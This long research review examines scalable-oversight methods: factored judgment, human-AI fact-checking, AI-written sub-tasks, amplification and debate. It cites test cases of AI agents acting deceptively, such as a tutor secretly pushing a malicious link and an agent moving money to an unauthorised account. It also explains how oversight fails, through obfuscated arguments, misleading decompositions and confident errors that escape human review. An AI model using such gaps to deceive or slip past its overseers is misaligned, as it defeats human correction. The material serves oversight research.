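Saunders and colleagues suggested letting people write rebuttals in their own words. A rebuttal could then state that the activists are adults, or that nothing in the subclaims concerns the political statement. This would probably have helped with both examples, because judges would get a summary of the context from someone who has all of it. But such a rebuttal could be wrong or dishonest, while a quote is hard to fake. Saunders and colleagues therefore proposed that each rebuttal have its own supporting quotes and be open to rebuttal, which adds more steps to judge.

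They also wanted to make each step simpler, train the judges better, and have several people check that a claim was clearly true or false before anyone built an argument for it. Simpler steps would make gaps like the one in the China example easier to spot, but they require larger trees, in which a sound argument has more chances to fail. Ought had already found in 2019 that large trees could become unmanageable.

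Some newer systems use software to combine the answers. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a way to check what AI agents have done: language models answer small yes-or-no questions, and a program combines the answers using formal logic. This should prevent mistakes in combining them, but it wouldn't necessarily help with the activists, because each question comes with only the part of the record that seems relevant to it. If the clues are scattered, a selection that looks sensible can still leave out the ones that matter.

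### The missing comparison

No group of judges saw a full tree or read the whole review. The results therefore suggest that people who see pieces of an argument can do better than people who see no argument, at least under some settings. They don't show how much better the judges would have done with the full tree and the whole review, so we can't attribute their mistakes to the narrow task.

The closest comparison is with the version that had quotes but no subclaims, where each judge saw a whole one-step argument. Accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.69 for the longer arguments that Ought divided among several judges. The difference is too small to conclude much from, and some judges of the longer arguments also had more text to read.

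Ought could have added two more groups of judges. The first would have seen each complete tree without the review. Comparing its verdicts with the combined verdicts of the single-step judges would have shown how much splitting the argument had worsened the verdicts. The second would have seen both the complete tree and the review, and its verdicts would have shown how much the selection of quotes had hidden. Reading 5,000 characters takes only a few minutes. Ought was using the reviews to represent material too long or difficult for any judge to read, but short reviews are useful for this because people can read them and check the result.

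The experiment had other weaknesses, most of which Saunders and colleagues list themselves. The employees who wrote the claims knew the experiment's purpose and had instructions to choose claims that suited small trees. The instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment. Many judges also saw more than one step of the same tree, which gave them some of the context they were supposed to lack. Ought excluded judgments when judges reported that this had affected them, but they may not always have noticed.

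Saunders and colleagues called the work exploratory and planned to improve on it, but *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought* says these experiments ended in late 2019, just before the results came out. Ought then turned to building Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts. Ought doesn't seem to have tested the fixes or run the missing comparison.

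## Fact-checking and safety judgments with sub-tasks assigned by AI

Ought never compared judges who saw one step of an argument with judges who saw all of it. Three recent studies come closer, because in each some people answered the questions unaided while others had an AI's help. The AI also took over a job that Ought's staff had done by hand, deciding which work should go to people and, in two of the studies, writing the sub-tasks. Rishub Jain, who helped to run the first study and led the other two, is now at Sampura Research, a non-profit that former Google DeepMind staff founded to continue this line of work.

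### Whole sentences the AI was unsure about

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) split fact-checking between people and AI by case. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot had given to real users. They asked an AI and a pool of paid online raters whether each sentence was accurate, and compared their answers with the verdicts of trained fact-checkers.

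The AI checked each sentence 50 times. Each time, it listed the factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed. For example, if 20 of 33 usable attempts gave the verdict "accurate", its confidence was 61%.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of the raters was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right about 71.3% and the AI about 60.5%. Using the raters' votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, higher than either alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which inflates the result a little, though the combination also beat the AI at a range of other cut-offs.

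Raters judged one sentence at a time, but they could see the chatbot's full answer and search the web. One typical sentence, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", can't be checked without knowing which elements it means, and the full answer named phosphorus and nitrogen. Nobody rated the sentences without the surrounding answer, so the study didn't measure how much the context helped, but missing context probably doesn't explain these raters' mistakes.

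### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They showed nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and showed a tenth group none of it. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the ten groups were right about the 280 sentences.

| What raters had from the AI | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
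|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

(The "about 45%" follows from the other figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts also had all the search results and quotations. If missing information caused their mistakes, they should have done at least as well as the raters who had only the quotations. Instead they did far worse on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, which is strong evidence of over-reliance. This happened even though they had read several warnings that the AI could be mistaken. In a repeat of the experiment, offering raters a bonus of an hour's pay for accurate work didn't solve the problem either.

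The quotations give raters context by showing what the AI looked at. Raters who had them were more accurate overall, but nearly all of the improvement came on sentences where the AI's verdict was right. On sentences where it was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could easily be chance. So evidence without verdicts let people benefit from the AI's research without lowering their catch rate, but it didn't clearly raise that rate. Raters also spent longer on each sentence when they had quotations, and the extra time may explain some of the benefit.

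The researchers also tried showing raters two opposing arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. This didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help them either. There was a lot to read, and raters may have ignored the arguments.

The researchers then gave the search results and quotations to a larger group to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The group's majority votes were correct for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole system from 89.3% to 91.3%.

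Some of that increase probably came from practice, because the larger group included people who had taken part in the earlier rounds, while the 89.3% came from the first round. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided individuals judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, up from 67.3%, and the combined system reached 90.3% when raters had no help from the AI. Giving them search results and quotations raised that figure negligibly, to 90.5%. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0%.

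The practised raters may have learned to find good evidence for themselves. Help that works for new raters may no longer help them a few months later, and a team that tested it only once wouldn't know.

### Questions that the AI divided up

Jain's next project split the work within a case. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected questions on subjects including obscure facts, long stories, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, which was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the paid online participants.

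The researchers tested sub-tasks on the questions where the model was least confident. The process had four steps:

1. The model broke the question into sub-tasks, about nine on average.
2. It answered each one and gave a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Participants had to answer the sub-tasks with a confidence below 0.8, which were a fifth of the total. They could also comment on the others.
4. The model combined all the answers into one final answer.

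The table compares the final answers on 122 test questions with those of unaided people and of the model alone. The human results are majority votes among the several people who worked on each question.

| Type of question | Questions | Right: people alone | Right: AI alone | Right: with sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Understanding a long story | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
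| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Other reasoning and expert questions | 57 | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

The gain on fact lookup is only two questions by majority vote, but it is larger in the individual results, where accuracy rose from 31.7% to 49.2%. The gain makes sense because each sub-task can stand alone once the earlier answer is filled in. For example, one question asks who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. One person can look up the year, 1940, and another can look up who won in 1940 without hearing about Pelosi. People also did a substantial share of the work, since the model sent them almost half of the sub-tasks.

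On long stories, people received only 0.5% of the sub-tasks, and the final score was the same as the model's own, so the improvement over unaided people came almost entirely from the model.

Dividing the work into sub-tasks worked poorly on the science questions, many of which require a chemist to consider several constraints together. On some questions, the model answered every sub-task confidently, sent nothing to a person and still got the final answer wrong. Unaided people's six right answers may overstate their ability, because the correct option was always listed first and people picked the first option more often than chance would predict.

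### How a malicious link became ten gardening questions

In one of the deception tests, participants in Xu and colleagues' study had to decide whether an AI tutor had behaved suspiciously in chats with other people. The tutor had secret instructions, such as to get those people to click a suspicious link.

One of these conversations was about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided it into ten sub-tasks on topics like removing weeds, choosing groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None of them covered the link or the tutor's motives.

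Suppose one sub-task is to name plants that keep weeds down, and a participant correctly answers creeping thyme. The other nine answers are correct too. The model then combines them into sound advice about a garden, and the user still clicks the link. Answering more carefully could not have prevented this, because the error was in the choice of sub-tasks.

The same thing happened with an agent that secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 sub-tasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered them all itself. In a third test, where an assistant defended false claims, the sub-tasks did at least include checking the claim, but none directly addressed whether the assistant was being deceptive.

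The sub-tasks left out the purpose of the check, but this missing context is only part of the explanation. According to the description of the interface, participants saw the original question beside the sub-tasks, so they may have known they were looking for deception but had nowhere obvious to report it, like the Korean translators whose form had no place for a verdict on the whole document. A participant could have written a warning in a comment about groundcover, but the model would have had to identify the warning as important.

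Over-reliance doesn't explain the failure well either. The model's direct answers were right for 14 of the 17 deception questions, so copying them would have produced a good score. Dividing up the questions led to wrong answers on some that the model had answered correctly when asked directly.

Seventeen questions is a very small sample, and they came from three separate tests of seven, six and four questions. But a score of zero still needs explaining, because each question had only two possible answers, and random guessing would get all 17 wrong about once in 131,000 tries. Always answering "not suspicious" would probably have done better too, since about a third of the conversations in the full collection were innocent. The score would make sense if the final answers often summarised the gardening advice without giving a verdict.

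### A catch rate that hardly moved

On the 76 questions that the model got wrong by itself, people were right 19.3% of the time unaided and 20.5% with sub-tasks. That is effectively no change, although the true difference could range from a fall of about six percentage points to a rise of about nine.

The sharp drop on deception questions barely affects this catch rate, because only three of the 76 questions were about deception. The catch rate alone would therefore make the sub-tasks look harmless. The drop shows up on the questions that the model got right, where accuracy fell from 43.5% to 35.8%.

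Xu and colleagues attribute the steady catch rate to participants answering sub-tasks without seeing the model's answers, which would have protected them from over-reliance. But the paper leaves unclear whether participants saw those answers. According to the description of the method and the caption of the interface screenshot, they did; according to the analysis of over-reliance, they didn't. If participants did see them, the explanation fails, and the result would be mildly encouraging evidence that people can see an AI's answers to sub-tasks without following its mistakes.

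The paper also reports the change in deception inconsistently. The introduction gives it as zero percentage points on all three tests, but zero was the final score. The detailed analysis gives falls of 57, 17 and 100 points, which match the results tables.

The same study tried a simpler kind of help, showing participants the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose by 17 points where the model was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the 5-point rise could be chance. The researchers call this over-reliance, which seems too strong because people didn't become worse at catching errors. However, 61% of responses adopted the model's suggestion when it was wrong.

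### Keeping the question in view

An obvious fix is to make sure that the sub-tasks help answer the original question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, by Shi, Christ and colleagues, describes a larger experiment that tried this. In it, 416 people made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions, most of them about safety, such as whether a household robot should carry out a risky instruction.

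In the new version, the AI (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) stated the overall goal, divided the task and explained why each sub-task was relevant. It answered each sub-task several times to measure its confidence. If the answers mostly agreed, it filled in an answer that the person could edit; otherwise, it left a blank. It then combined the answers, or divided the unresolved parts further, and the person reviewed the result.

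The earlier study's total failure on deception didn't recur. Both studies used conversations from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent does an ordinary job while possibly pursuing a harmful secret one. On 106 of these conversations, people were right about 61% of the time unaided and 71.7% with sub-tasks. The results are only loosely comparable, because the studies used different AIs and the earlier one tested sub-tasks on only a few hard cases. Still, the comparison suggests that stating the goal can keep the original question from being lost when the task is divided. But Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, so people could have improved just as much by copying its answers.

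Overall accuracy, based on the votes of three people per question, rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, however, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Converting the published percentages into counts per 1,000 questions shows how both can be true:

| | Questions | Right unaided | Right with sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini right | 634 | 493 | 565 |
| Gemini wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 |
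| All | 1,000 | 625 | 645 |

People gave 72 more right answers where Gemini was right and 52 fewer where it was wrong. An organisation that wants accurate answers might accept that, though it would be paying people for a small improvement over the roughly 63% Gemini scored alone. But an organisation that employs people to catch the AI's mistakes would have about two fifths fewer of them caught.

### Answers already filled in

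The pre-filled answers are the most likely cause. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the sub-tasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left no blanks. Participants in those sessions were reviewing an AI draft divided into sub-tasks rather than sharing the task with the AI.

One example shows how a draft split into pieces can steer a reviewer. Raters had to pick the better of two replies to a user who worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art. The first reply addressed the user's point, and the second opened with generic reassurance. The user and all three unaided raters preferred the first.

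The raters with sub-tasks saw a series of smaller questions. One was which reply gave more empathetic and detailed validation, and Gemini had already filled in the second reply as the answer. Another was whether the two replies shared the same text in the middle and at the end, and the answer was yes. For the question of which reply was better overall, the answer was again the second. All three raters chose the second reply. They took between 57 seconds and nearly six minutes, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for the unaided raters. Gemini's choice of questions had already favoured one reply, although the sub-tasks looked like careful reasoning.

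Another example helps separate over-reliance from missing context. A user asked about studies of music's harmful effects, and one reply ended by asking about a film the user had watched. Gemini's pre-filled answers noted that the user's message didn't mention a film and called the reference irrelevant. But the researchers had left out the earlier conversation, where the film may well have come up. All three raters with sub-tasks rejected the reply, although the user had preferred it.

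Raters couldn't check Gemini's objection without the earlier conversation. The unaided raters didn't have the conversation either, but all three chose the reply that the user had preferred. Gemini's answers introduced a bad argument, and the missing context made it hard to refute. The researchers picked these examples because all the raters had switched sides or because the effect was unusually large, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

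The results for a second kind of help also point to over-reliance. Other participants saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason, and no sub-tasks. Their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, much like the fall with sub-tasks. The effect therefore doesn't depend on dividing up the task, but both methods show people the AI's answers. On a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's favoured answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of the people who chose a suggestion chose the right one. They had no information about which answer Sonnet favoured, so its reasons may have misled them.

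Sub-tasks can also lead people to wrong answers when the AI's direct answer is right. For one question, participants had to name a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other Danes. Gemini could name the director, Nicolas Winding Refn, when it answered directly. But its pre-filled sub-tasks gave each of the three participants a different starting fact, and each reached a different wrong answer.

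### Why the comparison isn't causal

The groups behind the fall from 36.2% to 21.8% may not have been alike. Shi and colleagues collected the unaided and assisted answers in separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. On the questions about household robots, 11 people gave all the unaided answers and 43 gave the answers with sub-tasks. A few unusually careful people among those 11 could be enough to make assistance look worse.

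The pattern is still hard to explain by differences in ability. A weaker group would probably do worse on all the questions, but the group with sub-tasks did better where Gemini was right and worse where it was wrong. Over-reliance would produce this pattern, and so could more people in that group secretly consulting an AI of their own, although there is no evidence that they did.

"Gemini wrong" refers to answers Gemini gave by itself, which sometimes differed from the pre-filled answers people saw. For questions about facts and cultures, Gemini had web search when it answered by itself but not when it wrote the sub-tasks. These differences make it harder to tell how closely people followed what was on their screens.

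The study also didn't vary context, since every group saw the same questions. Its results are evidence that AI answers can reduce people's catch rate when context stays fixed, but they can't show what would happen if people saw a sub-task without the question it came from, as Ought's judges did.

### What remained after routing

A drop in how often people catch AI errors matters less if the system doesn't use all their answers. Shi and colleagues tested a rule that kept the AI's answer unless the person was more confident, after adjusting both confidence scores to match past accuracy. With this rule, on the questions that Gemini got wrong, the system was 1.7 points less accurate when people had sub-tasks than when they worked unaided, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the rule, on a similar measure, individual raters with sub-tasks were about 11 points less accurate than unaided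 raters.

The smaller gap is less reassuring than it sounds, because it came partly from the rule discarding good corrections from both groups. The rule used the AI's answer for 60–70% of questions. If an unaided person would have corrected an error but the AI was more confident, the system kept the error, so sub-tasks couldn't make that case any worse. The rule also discarded most of the benefit of sub-tasks, because it already used the AI's answer in many of the cases where the AI was right. For people who had seen Sonnet's suggested answers, a gap of 7.2 points remained.

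### Errors the AI makes confidently

Routing by confidence depends on the AI being less sure when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker met this condition fairly well, but most of its errors still went unchecked. It got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong. About 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences sent to people, and nobody checked the other 125 because the AI was confident about them. Unaided raters caught about 61% of the errors they were given, or less than a third of all the AI's errors. Even perfect raters could have raised the system's accuracy only to 93.5%.

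Accurate confidence scores don't guarantee good routing. For example, two AIs might each get 70 of 100 answers right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, meaning they match how often it is right, but they don't distinguish the 30 wrong answers from the others. The second gives 50 answers a confidence of 90% and gets 45 of them right, and gives the other 50 a confidence of 50% and gets 25 right. Its scores are equally well calibrated, but sending the 50 lower-confidence answers to people would give them 25 of its 30 errors.

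In Xu and colleagues' deception tests, GPT-5-mini was like the first AI. If someone picked one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right one would have the higher confidence score only about half the time. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because they contain almost no information about which answers are wrong. Across all subjects, the test set had 85 questions that people got right and the model got wrong. The routing rule sent nine of them to people and left 76 with the model, whose average confidence on these was 70%.

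Asking the AI the same question several times doesn't necessarily help catch its errors, because it can misread the question the same way every time. In 39 cases involving unsafe instructions for household robots, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, while people gave the right one. A rule that compared the AI's consistency with people's agreement with one another kept all 39 errors, because it chose the AI's answer in a tie. Another rule, which used a fixed cut-off for Gemini's confidence, sent 54 of 3,163 questions to people and recovered only 15 of the 418 corrections they could have made.

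People can also miss an AI's confident errors when they do review the case. In one conversation, an assistant told a user that their demographic group was statistically less likely to have eating disorders, which assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about it. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet was 95% confident that it wasn't, so a confidence rule would probably not have sent the case to a person. When three other raters saw Sonnet's suggested answers, two agreed that the assistant had been honest.

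Splitting a task into sub-tasks adds another way for an AI's confidence to mislead. GPT-5-mini was confident in its answers about groundcover and weeds, and they may well have been right, but its confidence didn't measure whether it had chosen the right sub-tasks. In the tests with the secretive tutor, it sent people only 4% of the sub-tasks.

Shi and colleagues also had another language model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it. This method recovered more of people's corrections than comparing levels of agreement did, but it also replaced more of the AI's right answers with wrong ones. On average, it was no more accurate than using the AI alone.

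Sending everything to people isn't the solution either, at least if their answers replace the AI's. The published figures imply that Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it was confident about, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right on about 82% of them. Replacing its verdicts with theirs would have corrected some of the 125 hidden errors but introduced more new errors than it removed.

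## Oversight proposals that depend on small checks

In the fact-checking study, trained fact-checkers supplied the right answers, so the researchers could tell when the AI was wrong. Nobody can supply such answers for work too long or too difficult for a person to judge. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI published three ideas for supervising this kind of work: iterated amplification, recursive summarisation and debate. Each breaks the work down until a person can judge a piece of it.

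### What the person sees

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person breaks a hard question into sub-questions, copies of an AI answer them, and the person combines the answers. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the person might ask about the cost, usefulness and risks of each, then decide how to weigh them. Developers then train the AI to give the combined answer directly. The process repeats with the improved AI answering the sub-questions, so the person can take on slightly harder questions each round.

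In the method Christiano and colleagues proposed, a person divides a question into sub-questions, which copies of an AI answer. The person sees the question and these answers. If the question is about a hundred-page design, they look at only small parts of it. Christiano and colleagues hoped that people could keep dividing a question until each piece depended on a few isolated facts. The method can make progress even if the division is inefficient, as long as a person with several copies of the AI does a little better than one copy alone. Their experiments don't show whether people can divide real tasks this way, because a hand-written program did the person's job and the tasks were puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network. The AI learned these almost as fast as one trained on the right answers, which shows that the training can work when someone already knows how to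 divide the task.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of a related method with real people. A program split each book, usually a novel, into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two AI summaries. They checked each summary only against the text the AI had summarised, which was a passage from the book at the lowest level and a group of summaries at higher levels, so they didn't have to read the whole book. Reading it would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment.

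Two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the AI's summaries from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Wu and colleagues found that the model's summaries often read like a list of events. The model also made mistakes because it lacked context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model reported a request for "her hand in marriage". A person who compared the summary with that passage alone could easily have approved it.

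*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that a person judge a debate between two AIs. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one AI says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one AI predicts that it can't change the judge's mind again. The judge never hears about beaches or weather, because an AI that changes the subject loses. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that both AIs do best by telling the truth.

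Irving and colleagues tested this with programs instead of people. The judge, an image classifier, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two other programs then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat all nine false digits to win an image. A few pixels can therefore be enough if opponents who see the whole image choose them. But the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest program won on only 74.4% of the images.

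### Errors that appear in no single piece

All three methods assume that every serious error in the whole appears as an error in some piece, and that the person judging that piece can recognise it. The first assumption holds for strictly logical arguments, as long as the steps that join the pieces also count as pieces. If the starting facts are right and every step follows from them, the conclusion can't be wrong.

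In many useful tasks, every small piece can look right when the whole is wrong. Suppose an AI forecasts an economy one year at a time, and for each year it picks a good result that had a one-in-five chance of happening. Every year looks plausible, but the chance of ten such years in a row is about one in ten million. Irving and colleagues recognised this problem for simulations that involve chance, but left it unsolved. An error can also go unnoticed because no piece covers it, like the malicious link in the conversation that an AI divided into gardening questions.

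Judges make mistakes even when an error appears in a piece. The usual remedy is to ask several people about each step. Suppose an argument has ten steps and fails if any step is rejected. Each judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps and correctly rejects 80% of flawed ones. With one judge per step, a sound argument has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of passing, so about 40% of sound arguments fail. The table shows how often three kinds of argument fail when a majority decides each step and the judges' mistakes are unrelated.

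| Judges per step | Sound argument | Argument with one flawed step | False argument with no flaw in any single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 87% | 40% |
| 3 | 7% | 90% | 7% |
| 5 | 1% | 94% | 1% |

Adding judges helps with the first two kinds of argument but makes the results worse for the third. When no single step contains the flaw, judges reject the argument only by accident, and a majority vote prevents most of these rejections. With five judges per step, 99% of these false arguments pass. The same can happen with a flawed step if all the judges lack the same piece of context, because the step will look sound to all of them.

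Debate should produce fewer false alarms, because a person judges only the step that the AIs dispute. With the same 5% error rate, a sound argument would lose about 5% of the time instead of 40%. But catching a flaw depends on the opposing AI's ability to find the flawed step. If it picked one of the ten steps at random, it would find a single flaw only one time in ten.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

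*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests of debate in which people argued about physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win. One was to make claims that were all true but misleading in combination, which the honest debater couldn't answer by attacking any one claim. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question to every round about which answer was better in light of all the claims. The debaters could then argue about the combination as if it were another claim.

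They had no fix for another tactic, which they called the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a flaw, but neither side knows where. For example, a quick test can show that a huge number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest AI could still claim that the number is prime because it has no factor below a certain point and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without finding a factor, which may be practically impossible. The AI can then keep splitting each range in two. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and if the number is the product of two primes, at most two of them are false.

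The honest debater can say only that each claim has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge may be unable to tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime number example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest AI could explain that factors are hard to find. But they built arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw nothing similar in them that would reveal the problem.

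Their honest arguments can require fine judgments. Two arguments that were less than half written out already had about 30 claims each, and the largest disagreement over any claim at the bottom was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is hard for someone who finds physics difficult.

This problem is different from missing context, because the debate would still fail if the judge had everything relevant to a step. The debaters don't know which step to show the judge. The problem also applies to amplification, where a person might ask sub-questions that the AI can't answer. It is less clear how hard the flaws were to find, since Barnes and Christiano didn't systematically show the arguments to other experts.

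### Arguing about probabilities

One way around the problem is to have the AI write out its entire argument in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates of this kind that an honest AI can win without the enormous computing power that the original theory assumed. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version people can judge may be far too long to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

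In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the second AI has a different task. The first AI, the prover, still divides its claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge.

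Suppose a dishonest AI prover gives an AI estimator ten subclaims, and both know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails. In a simplified, one-round version, the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. The prover gains 0.1, the size of the estimator's error, if the subclaim is true, and loses 0.9 if it is false. It will be right nine times in ten, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or zero, which means that hiding the flaw from both AIs no longer helps it.

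The difficulty is that an estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover, by assigning slightly low probabilities to many true subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can still win, but only under two conditions. It must be able to answer every subclaim that might come up, and its argument must be stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

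P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

where a small *ρ* means a stable argument. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug say it works, and the claim is that most of them do. For this claim, *ρ* is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance. For a chain of 50 steps that must all hold, *ρ* is 50, and the same 1% doubts could add up to 50%. The honest prover therefore needs arguments with evidence to spare. If it has only a long chain, the method will reject its true conclusion. Ought's film-review experiment had a similar problem with true claims.

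The estimator's computation also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to use few subclaims at each step and more levels. But adding levels shrinks the honest prover's guaranteed reward, which is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) for *d* levels. With a *ρ* of 4 and five levels, the reward is 1/4,096, which might be hard to detect in training.

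The proof is a real advance on the obfuscation problem, although an earlier version contained a mistake that three of its authors found and corrected in the July 2026 version. But it assumes that the human answer about the last small piece is correct, so it doesn't address whether people can judge such pieces well. If that piece were the sentence about the heroine's hand, the debaters could follow every rule and the verdict could still be wrong.

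### Protection from misleading context

Hiding the rest of a task can also make an answer better. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested this on an early Anthropic model in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They wanted the model's written reasoning to be faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. Someone who checks unfaithful reasoning may find nothing wrong with it because it leaves out the actual cause of the mistake.

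The model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions in several ways. In one, it reasoned step by step as usual. In another, it wrote and answered sub-questions in a single piece of text that included the original question. In a third, it answered each sub-question separately, without the original question, and then combined the answers. The researchers also added misleading material, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed.

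| | Ordinary reasoning | Sub-questions together | Sub-questions separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Change in accuracy with misleading material | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

The last two columns nearly isolate the effect of context, since the model used sub-questions in both. Separating the sub-questions lowered accuracy by 3.8 points but prevented most of the damage from misleading material. Dividing the question without separating the sub-questions gave no such protection, but it accounted for most of the improvement in the bottom row, where a higher figure suggests that the model relied on its written reasoning.

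If the changes in the second row apply to the accuracies in the first, the separated version would be the most accurate of the three when the context is misleading, at about 78%, and the least accurate when it isn't. Whether to hide context therefore depends partly on who controls it. Anthropic similarly hid a coding agent's explanations from the program that checks the agent's actions. Hiding context doesn't fully protect the model, because a misleading detail can get into a sub-question, and the model sees the original question again when it combines the answers.

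These results come from a 2023 model answering its own sub-questions, and they don't show that people would catch more errors if they saw less. But they suggest a reason to separate an AI's opinions from the facts a person needs. The fact-checking raters did better when they saw only the AI's quotations than when they also saw its reasoning and verdicts.

### Specialists who judge only their own field

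A task can also be too broad for one expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) suggests asking each specialist a narrow question about the whole case, whereas Ought's judges worked from fragments. A heart specialist can often confidently rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

The method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialist. For each question, the organisers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer is in their field. A yes reveals the right answer, and a no rules out one wrong answer. From the noes alone, the organisers can estimate how often an AI is right:

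accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

Here *K* is the number of options, and *q* is the share of questions on which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. If there are four options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 95% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the ruled-out option, so an AI that picks that option on 5% of questions is estimated to be wrong on 15%.

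Because a "no" carries less information than a right answer, the organisers in this example would need about 3.4 times as many "no" answers to get an equally precise estimate. They would need about 71 times as many with 16 options and an AI that is right a fifth of the time, which is roughly the situation in one of the paper's tests on Japanese financial reports.

A check that estimates an AI's accuracy can still miss many of its individual errors. When the AI gives a wrong answer, one randomly chosen specialist exposes it only if they are responsible for the right option or the one the AI chose. This catches at most 50% of errors with four options and 12.5% with 16. Asking every specialist about every case would catch every error only if the specialists never made mistakes.

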